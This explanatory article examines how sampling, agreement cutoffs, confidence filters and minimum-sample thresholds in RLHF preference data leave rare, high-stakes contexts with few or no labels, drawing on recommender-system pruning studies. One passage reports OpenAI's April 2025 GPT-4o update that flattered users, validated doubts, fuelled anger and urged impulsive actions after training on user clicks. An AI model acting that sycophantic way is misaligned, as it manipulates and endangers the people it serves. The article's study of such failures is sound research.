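# Minimum-sample thresholds in feedback data and the rare situations they leave without supervision

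## How feedback data are collected and where cases are dropped

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To work as assistants, these models need further training, which developers call post-training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of a large model without it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of web pages about governors, senators and plant varieties. A model with post-training answers in two sentences and stops. Much of post-training relies on feedback, in which people or other models compare answers and record which one is better.

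Feedback costs money and contains mistakes, so developers choose which requests to collect it on and later discard some of it. They commonly use a minimum-sample threshold, a rule that drops or ignores any group with fewer than a set number of examples, votes or users. These rules affect rare situations most, and some of those carry high stakes. For example, far fewer users are people in psychosis asking whether the neighbours are listening than people asking about a bill.

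### Contexts and the long tail

A context is a kind of situation in which people use a model, such as a billing question or a conversation with a person in psychosis. The head is the few contexts that make up most use, and the long tail is the many contexts that are each rare.

The share of conversations that falls into the most common categories depends partly on how an analyst draws those categories. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, sorted a week of sampled conversations from February into the work tasks of a US occupational catalogue. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations on its website, down from 24% in November 2025. They made up 33% of the traffic through its API, which developers use to build Claude into software and which also carries much of the traffic from Anthropic's own coding tool. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM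 Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) used a different dataset and sorting method, and found that ten topics covered over 78% of the prompts that its method could classify. The paper gives this skew as a reason to put the dominant topics first in model training. About 24,000 prompts fitted no topic, so an unusual request may not have a category to be counted in.

A topic's share of conversations drops quickly outside the most common topics. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with assistants, travel accounts for 9.0%, politics and elections for 0.3%, news for 0.2% and fan fiction for 0.1%. At that rate, a developer who draws 10,000 prompts at random gets about ten on fan fiction.

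### One prompt on its way into the data

A user's question to an assistant, such as why their phone bill has doubled, has to pass through several stages before it can influence training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a well-documented public dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, assembled at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

The team took prompts from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations, one of about 90,000 and one of about a million. They used stratified sampling, dividing the pool into groups by topic and complexity, or by language, and drawing from each. The groups remained unequal in size. The multilingual part covers thirteen languages, roughly in proportion to the source, from Chinese at 30.2% to Indonesian at 2.1%. The team also removed prompts and answers containing profanity, harmful or illegal content, or personal information.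 This screening might well remove a message from somebody in crisis, while a billing question would pass unless the user had included an account number.

Two models from a pool of 17 then each wrote an answer. Three to five annotators compared the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. They could also mark both answers as invalid. The team discarded samples on which annotators disagreed widely and averaged the three closest scores for each of the others. If the average rounded to zero, the team kept the tie in the published data but did not train on it.

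What comes out at the end is a preference pair: one prompt, two answers to it, and a label saying which answer is better.

A model can also act as the judge. Lambert estimates that one human judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but with little systematic bias, and model labels consistent but prone to systematic bias.

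Commercial developers follow the same general steps but publish less about them. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI took prompts from its own users, removed duplicates, capped the number per user and filtered out personal data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found no further information on how prompts reach the training set for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic states in its current training notice that Claude generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them. The user data in its training come from submitted feedback, conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy, and people who have opted in. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filters for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Exact rules are therefore public mainly for open datasets, and nobody outside the largest developers knows how far those developers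 use the same rules.

### From labels to behaviour

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to score answers. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a judge prefers A. If one explanation of the phone bill scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives P = 0.73, so the first should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because P depends only on the difference between the scores.

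Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average error over the whole dataset. The error for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the annotators preferred the first explanation and 1.31 if they preferred the second. A context that supplies one pair in a thousand therefore has about a thousandth of the weight in the average, and a context with no pairs has none. The reward model will still score any text it receives, including answers in contexts where it had no training pairs.

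The next step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimizing too hard for its scores makes the assistant worse. The prompts at this stage may differ from those the annotators saw. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and Lambert notes that its developers did not document whether the two sets overlapped. Reinforcement learning can therefore include a context that is absent from the preference pairs, and the reward model's scores for that context are then based entirely on other contexts.

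Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model's starting point. It also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the change in an answer's probability as the score. DPO learns from the same pairs as a reward model, so neither method can use a pair that a filter removes.

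Some tasks can be scored without a judge. If the question is the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a short program can look for 77 in the answer and return 1 or 0, and a developer can run computer code against tests. Even this kind of training drops cases, because some recipes skip every prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Attempts that all get the same score offer no contrast to learn from. No such check exists for a reply to a frightened person, so developers still depend on the judgement of a person or of a model working from a written checklist.

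### No labels, few labels and wrong labels

An unsupervised context is one for which no label remains in the training data. (The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", which refers to methods that find patterns in unlabelled data.) The assistant still answers in such a context, but it extrapolates, meaning that its training on other contexts determines how it answers.

A context with only a few labels has a different problem, which is that the majority can be wrong by chance. Suppose each label is right three times in four and the mistakes are independent. The majority of five labels is then wrong about one time in ten, while the majority of fifty-one is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

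A minimum count also doesn't help when many labels are wrong in the same direction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. In April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o update trained partly on a new reward signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main signal that held such behaviour in check, and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. If so, more clicks of the same kind would not have helped.

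### Where cases leave, and why builders let them go

Cases drop out at five points:

- With popularity sampling, developers choose training prompts in proportion to how often they occur, or choose only the most frequent, so a rare context enters with few prompts or none.
- A minimum-sample threshold removes small groups outright, as in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which charts conversation length only for topics with at least 100 conversations.
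- An agreement cutoff drops an example when its annotators disagree by more than a set amount, which for Wang and colleagues was two points on their scale.
- A confidence filter drops an example when a model's score for it is too uncertain or contradicts the label, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one that keeps pairs from an unverified pool only where other models agree with the label.
- A privacy minimum hides any group with too few users from summaries of how people use a product, so that a developer who plans data collection from those summaries never learns that the group exists.

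The Australian threshold applies to a chart, not a training set. Such charts affect training only when developers use them to decide what data to collect.

Developers have good reason to filter feedback data, because the labels are noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites earlier projects in which agreement on preferences was 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of the share of wrong labels in public datasets that range from slight to nearly 50%, and warns that reward models tend to memorise the errors. Paying to train on labels that are no better than chance wastes money, because they contain no useful information.

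The harm this noise does is less clear. When Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, although the predicted probabilities moved closer to one half. This is evidence against very aggressive filtering. But real mistakes are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts than on simple, clear ones. Where errors are concentrated, there are fewer correct labels to outweigh them, so the experiment probably understates the damage in those contexts.

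Small groups give unreliable estimates for the same reason the five labels did, and an average over three conversations can be more misleading than no figure at all. When Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of Claude users to their usage records, it left out respondents with fewer than five sessions "to reduce sampling noise", a choice few statisticians would object to.

When a developer leaves a context out of the training data, the assistant still answers people in that context, and nothing in its answers shows that the context was left out. A group left out of an analyst's table, by contrast, shows up as a gap or at least a footnote.

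## How many examples of a rare situation survive sampling and filtering

With popularity sampling, a context that makes up a share p of use supplies an expected n × p prompts to a sample of size n. In a sample of 40,000, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, a context that makes up 1% of use supplies about 400 prompts. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a context that rare would supply about four.

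### Chance in small samples

Four is an average, and the actual number varies from one random draw to the next. For a rare context it closely follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of unlikely, independent events:

P(k examples) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!, where λ = n × p

The standard deviation is the square root of λ, so a context with a frequency of 0.01% gets four examples on average, give or take two. Its chance of getting none is e^(−4), or 1.8%, and its chance of getting ten or more is 0.8%.

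| Share of use | Expected examples in 40,000 | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | practically zero | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 40 | practically zero | over 99.9% |
| 0.03% | 12 | under 0.001% | 76% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 67% | practically zero |

A minimum of ten examples hardly affects contexts that each make up 0.1% of use, but it removes almost every context at 0.01%. Suppose there are a thousand contexts at 0.01%, which together make up 10% of use. The sample will contain no examples of about 18 of them, and only about eight will reach ten examples. A developer who drops the rest loses 99% of these contexts, which account for almost a tenth of all use. The eight that remain reached the minimum by chance, and they have about two and a half times as many examples as their share of use would predict.

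Collecting more prompts adds examples of a rare context slowly. To have a 95% chance of at least ten examples from a context that makes up 0.01% of prompts, a developer needs about 157,000 prompts. Public preference datasets range from about 10,000 to 300,000 examples, according to Shen and colleagues, so they would be expected to contain between one and thirty examples of that context. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgement, going from 40,000 prompts to 157,000 costs at least $117,000 and adds about twelve examples of the context, though the other added prompts are useful too. A dataset's content may matter more than its size. On a benchmark for reward models, Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, a more general dataset from Anthropic.

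### Several filters in a row

A filter's retention rate for a context is the share of that context's examples the filter keeps. When developers apply one filter after another, the rates multiply. The following example uses invented rates.

A situation that makes up 0.1% of use starts with 40 examples in a sample of 40,000. An agreement cutoff keeps 40% of them, or 16, and 80% of all other examples. A confidence filter then keeps 35% of those 16, or about 6, and 70% of the other examples that remain.

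| Stage | Rare context | Everything else | Context's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 40 | 39,960 | 0.10% |
| After the agreement cutoff | 16 | 31,968 | 0.05% |
| After the confidence filter | 5.6 | 22,378 | 0.025% |

Filtering keeps 14% of the context's examples and 56% of all others, so the context's share of the data falls to a quarter of what it was. The number of surviving examples still follows a Poisson distribution, now with an average of 5.6. The chance of ten or more surviving is 6%, so a minimum of ten would usually remove the context.

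Neither filter alone would usually leave the context with fewer than ten examples. The context would have a 96% chance of reaching ten with only the agreement cutoff, and an 89% chance with only the confidence filter. A team that tested its filters one at a time could reasonably conclude that both were safe for this context. If the team applied the minimum to the raw sample, the context would pass with 40 examples and then go into training with five or six. If the team applied it after filtering, the context would usually be dropped and have no examples in training.

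The rates multiply in this way only if the 35% refers to the examples that remain after the agreement cutoff. If a developer measures each filter separately on the full sample, the result depends on how far the filters overlap. If every example that passes the stricter filter also passes the other, the context keeps 35% of its examples, or 14, while everything else keeps 70%, so the context's share only halves. If every example of the context that passes one filter fails the other, none survives. At least half of the ordinary examples would still survive, because one filter passes 80% of them and the other passes 70%, so at least 50% must pass both. Some overlap seems likely, since an ambiguous prompt can both divide annotators and lower a model's confidence. Multiplying separately measured rates would therefore probably overstate the loss.

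The invented rates may also be too harsh. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that the final agreement cutoff for *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, removed about 10% of samples. But this overall figure tells us very little about losses in a rare context. A context that makes up 0.1% of the data could lose 60% of its examples and add at most 0.06 percentage points to the overall loss.

### Why analysts set minimums

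Minimums exist because small groups give imprecise estimates. Suppose a developer wants to know how often judges prefer a reply that gently questions a frightened person's belief to one that goes along with it. With k independent labels and a true rate of q, the standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/k). When q is near one half, this is about 0.5/√k, or 0.16 for ten labels and 0.05 for a hundred. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side, so if ten labels split evenly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With a hundred evenly split labels, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

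If judges are evenly divided, ten labels will still split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. An analyst who publishes a separate preference rate for each context therefore has good reason to leave out contexts with only ten labels.

This argument is weaker for training data. A reward model fits all the pairs together, so a few pairs about psychosis can add to what it learns from pairs about grief or fear. The noise in those few labels is still a problem, but deleting them also removes the only direct evidence about that context. One milder option is partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average.

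### Estimating how much a sample misses

Developers cannot list the contexts that never entered their sample, but they can estimate how much of use those contexts make up. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The quantity of interest is the missing mass, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the total probability of everything that does not appear in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate of it is very simple:

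estimated unseen share = number of contexts with exactly one example / n

If a developer sorts 40,000 random prompts into contexts and 800 contexts have only one example each, then an estimated 800/40,000, or 2%, of future requests would come from contexts with no example in the sample.

This works because, if one prompt is removed from the sample, its context will be missing from the rest only if that prompt was the context's single example. The share of single examples is therefore the share of prompts whose context would be new to a sample of the other n − 1 prompts. If context i has probability p_i, the expected unseen share is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n, and the expected estimate is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). The two differ by at most 1/n.

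A developer can use the same reasoning to estimate how much future use belongs to contexts with fewer than ten examples, by taking the share of sampled prompts whose contexts have ten or fewer. If that share is 9%, a minimum-sample threshold of ten will remove contexts that account for roughly 9% of future use.

The estimate is fairly precise in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which for 40,000 prompts is a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. That is good enough if the unseen share is 2%, but if it is 0.01%, the guarantee is almost no help in judging whether the estimate is near the truth or many times too large.

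Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator can learn the unseen share to within a given relative error for every possible distribution. Good-Turing fails, for example, when each context is half as common as the one before it. Few contexts are then likely to appear exactly once, so the number that do is erratic and sometimes zero, even though other contexts remain unseen.

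The Good-Turing method does work for heavy-tailed distributions, in which frequencies fall off roughly as a power law and there are many rare contexts. Ayed (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, shows that for these distributions no estimator can improve on Good-Turing's rate of convergence by more than a slowly varying factor. The relative error shrinks no faster than about n^(−α/2), where n is the number of prompts and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for heavier tails. If α is one half, a developer would need sixteen times as many prompts to halve the relative error. Conversations with assistants probably have a heavy tail, which favours the method.

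The Good-Turing estimate requires a random sample, so the developer has to calculate it before filtering the data or deliberately balancing topics. (For contexts that do enter the sample, the developer can count what each filter removes.) The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides use into contexts. The estimated unseen share will be zero if a classifier puts every prompt into one of twenty broad topics, because each topic will have many examples, and close to 100% if every differently worded prompt counts as its own context. The result is also a single percentage, which doesn't show whether the missing requests are trivia questions or pleas for help.

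### Vote minimums in data from forums

Some early preference datasets took their labels from existing votes on internet forums, so they needed no annotators. *Stanford Human Preferences* (2023), by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, has 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit forums. Each pair consists of two comments on the same post. The comment labeled as better earned a higher score even though it was posted later and had less time to collect votes.

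The team considered only forums with at least 100,000 subscribers. Because Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a forum's thousand highest-scoring posts, the team started with those and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each, which produced up to 7,500 posts per forum. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The team kept a pair of comments only if the post had a score of at least 10 and both comments had scores of at least 2.

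A question that interests few readers is less likely to survive each stage, even if its answers are good. According to the documentation, scores are higher where there is more traffic, so a fixed minimum of 10 probably removes a larger share of posts from quieter forums. The pairs are spread very unevenly across the 18 forums. The cooking and baking forums supply about 98,000 pairs, a quarter of the total, while the forum for medical questions supplies 7,219, or 1.9%. No forum is specifically about mental health. Vote minimums only partly explain the unevenness, because the team also chose the forums by hand and posts differ in how many comments they attract.

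Counting pairs can also overstate the amount of evidence. The team took at most 50 comments per post, but 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs. Five comments can form ten pairs, so in principle a context could meet a ten-pair minimum with comments from a single post.

Some evidence favours even stricter selection. The Stanford team trained a model on cooking questions using only pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other, with at most five pairs per post. Accuracy rose on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, and the team saw "no real downsides". But the test pairs came from the same cooking forum, so the experiment could not detect a loss of accuracy in subjects that strict selection would leave with fewer examples.

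A sampling rule can disadvantage little-read questions even if it sets no minimum number of votes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prepared 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored each answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added one point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with negative votes got −1. They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions without two such answers.

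Under this rule, a single upvote can be enough to separate two answers, because an answer with one vote scores 1 and an answer with none scores 0. But five and ten upvotes both round to 3, so answers with those counts tie unless the asker accepted one of them. A question with only one answer is excluded. An obscure question is more likely to have only one answer, or several that nobody has voted on.

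### Choosing prompts by group

Developers who collect new labels can avoid some of these problems with stratified sampling, because they choose how many prompts to take from each group. The HelpSteer datasets show two ways to stratify, with very different results for rare groups.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) largely kept the language proportions of its source, a collection of ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT. Of its 8,063 comparisons in thirteen languages, only about 170 are in Indonesian. Sampling each language in proportion to its share of the source keeps a language from being underrepresented by chance, but it doesn't raise the expected number of examples. Arabic, Hindi and Swahili are not among the thirteen languages, so they get no examples.

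Even so, the thirteen languages are a large improvement on HelpSteer2. For that dataset, the team removed every non-English prompt because it did not expect its annotators, all fluent English speakers based in the United States, to know other languages. It also removed prompts containing code, which the annotators lacked the expertise to judge. For HelpSteer3, the team recruited specialists in both areas. In this case the developers knew which kinds of prompts they had left out and could pay to add them.

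For general and scientific questions in English, HelpSteer3 used software to sort prompts into about 4,400 topics, then sampled equally across the topics, giving extra weight to complex prompts. These parts of the preference data contain 23,556 comparisons, or about 5.4 per topic on average. If every topic got an equal share, topics that make up less than 1/4,400 of use, or 0.023%, would get more examples than in a random sample, and more common topics would get fewer. A topic at 0.01% of use would go from an expected 2.4 examples to 5.4, but a minimum of ten examples per topic would remove most of that gain.

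Before this stage, the team excluded English prompts shorter than ten characters because most of them are greetings. The rule would also exclude a message that says only "help me", which has seven characters.

Equal sampling also does not help with a rare context hidden inside a common topic, and it can leave fewer examples of that context in the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complaints about neighbours form one topic and make up 0.5% of use, and that 2% of these complaints come from people in psychosis who believe the neighbours are listening to them. Such messages are then 0.01% of all use, so a random sample of 23,556 prompts would contain 2.4 of them on average. With equal sampling, the whole topic gets 5.4 prompts, so the expected number from people in psychosis falls to 0.1, and the chance of having at least one drops from about 90% to 10%. If someone had made these messages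 a separate group, they would get about five examples, like any other topic.

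## Minimum-interaction rules and popularity bias in recommender systems

Developers of AI assistants rarely publish how much feedback data their minimum-sample thresholds remove, but researchers have measured this loss for recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or music.

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which uses other users' choices to predict what someone will like. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the task as filling in a table. Each row is a user, each column is an item such as a film, and most cells are empty because most people have rated few films. If two users rated the same films similarly, an algorithm can use one user's ratings to fill gaps in the other's row. It has little data on a user who has rated only two or three films.

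### How k-core pruning works

Researchers often drop users or items with fewer than k interactions, such as ratings or purchases. This practice, called k-core pruning, is a minimum-sample threshold for people or products instead of contexts. Some researchers apply the minimum only to users, while strict k-core pruning applies it to both users and items and repeats until everything left meets it. The table shows the result for five invented users and four films with a minimum of two.

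| User | Films rated | Minimum for users only | Minimum for users and films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | kept | kept |
| Ben | A, B | kept | kept |
| Cleo | B, C | kept | kept |
| Dev | C, D | kept | dropped |
| Eve | D | dropped | dropped |

Eve has one rating, so both versions drop her. Film D then has only one rating left, from Dev. The strict version drops the film, which leaves Dev with one rating, so it drops him too. The users-only version removes one of the five users and one of the ten ratings, while the strict version removes two users and three ratings.

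Dev met the minimum at the start and was removed only because Eve was. Feedback data could lose cases the same way if a developer set minimums for both annotators and topics, because removing an annotator who made few comparisons can push a topic below its minimum.

### What the MovieLens minimum removes

MovieLens, which contains film ratings from the website of the same name, is the most widely used dataset in the field. Almost every version leaves out users with fewer than 20 ratings. Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, measured the effect using the one version that includes all users. In a random sample of about 70,800 users, 42% had fewer than 20 ratings, but they supplied only 5% of all ratings. The 3% of users with 500 or more ratings supplied 28%. A researcher who looked only at the share of ratings kept could easily miss how many users the minimum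 removes.

Beel and Brunel then ran six collaborative filtering algorithms. The typical error in a predicted rating (the root mean square error) was 1.03 for users with fewer than 20 ratings and 0.84 for the others. Beel and Brunel appear to have run the algorithms on each group's data separately, so the gap may partly reflect how few ratings the first group supplied for training. For all users, the error was 0.86, so the usual minimum makes the algorithms look about 2% better by leaving out people for whom they do badly. Beel and Brunel stress that the algorithms themselves have not improved.

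The minimum did not change which algorithm came first, second or last, so it did no harm for a researcher who only wants to choose among these six. Joseph Konstan, one of the founders of MovieLens, gave Beel and Brunel two other reasons for it. Researchers need enough ratings per user to divide between training and testing, and a new user's earliest ratings depend heavily on which films the site shows at sign-up, a bias that a larger sample would not remove.

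Beel and Brunel found that 48% of 88 papers using existing datasets at the 2017 and 2018 meetings of the main recommender conference relied at least partly on pruned data. They call their counts ballpark figures because one person read the papers quickly. They also cite much harsher pruning in two earlier projects, which kept 1.2% and 0.58% of their original documents. They conclude that pruning is not generally malpractice but is "certainly not a best-practice either".

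### The same minimum in five datasets

*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Beel, extended the comparison to five datasets, eleven algorithms and minimums of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 interactions. The datasets cover Amazon reviews of CDs and of toys, MovieLens film ratings, Yelp business reviews, and visits to places recorded on the social network Gowalla. Where the data had star ratings, Winter kept only those of four or more. She then drew three million interactions at random from each dataset and applied each minimum to users only.

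| Dataset | Users lost, minimum 5 | Interactions lost, minimum 5 | Users lost, minimum 20 | Interactions lost, minimum 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 25% | 2% | 65% | 17% |
| MovieLens | 50% | 9% | 85% | 39% |
| Amazon CDs | 72% | 16% | 93% | 40% |
| Amazon toys | 75% | 17% | 93% | 39% |
| Yelp | 86% | 42% | 98% | 73% |

A minimum of 5 interactions removed 86% of users from the Yelp sample but only 25% from the Gowalla sample, mainly because the average user had about 3 interactions in Yelp and about 29 in Gowalla. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a rule removes. Winter also cites a review in which 44% of studies did not report how they had prepared their data, so readers of those studies could not have known even the threshold.

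The 85% loss for MovieLens is compatible with Beel and Brunel's 42% because the two figures measure different things. Beel and Brunel sampled whole users with all their ratings. Winter sampled individual interactions, which cut the average MovieLens user from 102 interactions to 11 before she applied any minimum. A user with 100 ratings would have kept about nine, so a minimum of 20 would usually remove that user. Developers who collect preference pairs also choose whether to sample or filter first. A minimum of 20 examples per context removes far more contexts if they apply it to a small sample than if they apply it to the full pool of prompts.

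### Pruned and unpruned tests

Winter also tested the algorithms' recommendations. For each user, she put 80% of the interactions in a training set and hid the other 20%. Each algorithm then recommended ten items and received a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing more of the hidden items near the top of the list.

She ran two kinds of test. In the pruned test, the training and test data both came from users who met the minimum. In the unpruned test, the algorithms trained on the same pruned data, but the test data came from all users, including those with few interactions.

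Removing light users from a test can raise an algorithm's average score without changing its recommendations. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.10 for heavy users and 0.02 for light users, and each group makes up half of the test. Without the light users, its average rises from 0.06 to 0.10.

Heavy users are also easier to score well on. A user with 100 interactions has 20 hidden items that a recommendation could match, while a user with 5 has only one. Winter tested one algorithm that recommended items at random and so could not learn anything. On MovieLens, its score in the pruned test still rose from 0.0002 with no minimum to 0.0011 with a minimum of 100. The test had become easier, partly because pruning also removed about a fifth of the films.

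With a minimum of 100 interactions, the five older methods in the pruned test scored between 21% and 96% higher on average than without pruning, but DiffRec, a newer method based on neural networks, scored 80% lower. Pruning makes the test easier but also shrinks the training set, and the loss of data probably hurt DiffRec more than the easier test helped it.

The smaller training sets also make the unpruned tests hard to interpret. With a minimum of 100, the MovieLens and Yelp sets kept less than 15% of their interactions. Scores in the unpruned tests generally fell as the minimum rose, but that could be because the algorithms were trained without light users or because they had less data. Winter did not include a model trained on an equally small random sample, which was needed to separate these explanations. The unpruned tests also lack a model trained on unpruned data.

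Some scores in the unpruned test are too strange to accept without checking. With a minimum of 5 on Amazon toys, the SimpleX algorithm scored 0.0004 in the pruned test and 0.4901 in the unpruned one, over a thousand times as much, even though it was choosing among roughly 1.7 million products. On Gowalla, a method that compares similar users fell from 0.0523 in the pruned test to 0.0031 in the unpruned one. The same minimum had removed only 2% of Gowalla's interactions, so pruning is unlikely to explain the drop.

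Winter suggests that the newer algorithms cope better with light users. In a comment on the thesis, Beel treats the fall in SimpleX's scores under heavier pruning as evidence that aggressive pruning harms generalisation. But the three algorithms whose average scores jumped all ran in one library, RecBole, while all those in the other library, LensKit, did far worse than before. This suggests a technical problem, such as test data leaking into training or the two libraries handling the test differently. The thesis is good evidence of how many users a minimum removes, but its unpruned tests are weak evidence of how removing them affects recommendation quality.

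### Popularity bias and its feedback loop

Even without a minimum, rarely rated items can disappear from what users see. Popularity bias is the tendency of recommender systems to show popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) describe in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* how this bias can reinforce itself. An algorithm learns from past interactions, most of which involve popular items, and shows those items more often. More people then choose them, and those choices are used in the next round of training.

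A small difference can grow quickly in this way. Suppose two equally good films start with 12 and 10 ratings, and a system recommends only the film with more ratings. If 1,000 people see the recommendation and 5% rate the film, the counts become 62 and 10. The next version of the system then has much more data in favour of the first film, although it is no better than the second.

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, studied how this bias affects people with unusual tastes. They used a MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings by 6,040 users and counted the 20% of films with the most ratings as popular. The niche group was the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their records. Over half of the films they had rated were unpopular, yet almost all the films that the algorithms recommended to them were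 popular. The algorithms recommended a larger share of popular films to every group than its users had rated, and the gap was largest for the niche group.

These users had rated more films on average than the others, and the dataset excluded anyone with fewer than 20 ratings, so a shortage of data about them does not explain the result. The shortage was in data about the films they liked. Similarly, a context in feedback data could pass a minimum of ten examples and still have very little influence on a reward model.

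Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021) measured this concentration in a follow-up paper, *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*. In the same dataset, 111 films (less than 3% of the total) had received just over 20% of the ratings. These films made up more than 64% of the recommendations from one algorithm, more than 74% from another and 100% from a third. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, even with the same data.

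Both studies compare recommendations with people's past ratings, without asking users whether they were unhappy with the suggestions. Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that studies with users or live systems were very rare. One exception was a large field test at a North American retailer, where a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products more, so overall sales became less diverse. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also warn against assuming that popularity bias is always harmful, since popular items are often good and are a sensible first suggestion for a new user.

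Standard tests make the bias harder to notice. As Castells and Jannach explain, the items with the most training data usually also have the most test data, so an algorithm that recommends popular items scores well. In the pruned test on the MovieLens data with a minimum of 50, the best of Winter's eleven algorithms simply recommended the most popular items, although its lead was tiny.

AI assistants could develop a similar loop. If an assistant answers certain kinds of questions badly, people may stop asking them, and a developer who samples prompts by popularity would then collect even fewer examples of them. This is speculation, as none of these studies examined assistants.

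### Weighting ratings that are missing not at random

People tend to watch and rate films that they expect to like. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply a standard correction called inverse-propensity weighting. It divides each observed value by the probability of observing it:

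estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (rating / chance of observing that rating)

Here N is the number of all possible ratings, including the missing ones. Suppose 100 people have seen a film. Fifty are fans who would give it five stars and fifty are critics who would give it one, so the true average is 3. Each fan has an 80% chance of posting a rating and each critic a 10% chance. The site can then expect 40 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, which average 4.56. The weighted estimate is:

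(1/100) × (40 × 5/0.8 + 5 × 1/0.1) = (250 + 50)/100 = 3

Each critic's rating counts for ten people because nine critics in ten stay silent, while each fan's rating counts for only 1.25.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens data after filling in all the missing ratings, so they could calculate the true errors. They then revealed about 5% of the table, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to many films that deserved one, and another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings put them at 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places. But Schnabel and colleagues had set the probabilities of ratings being revealed themselves, and with real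 users researchers have to estimate them.

The correction becomes unreliable when the probabilities are very small. If each critic has only a 1% chance of posting a rating, there is a 61% chance that none of the fifty will. In that case, with 40 ratings from fans, the estimate is 2.5. If one critic does post, that single rating counts for a hundred people and the estimate jumps to 3.5. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a researcher normally has only one dataset.

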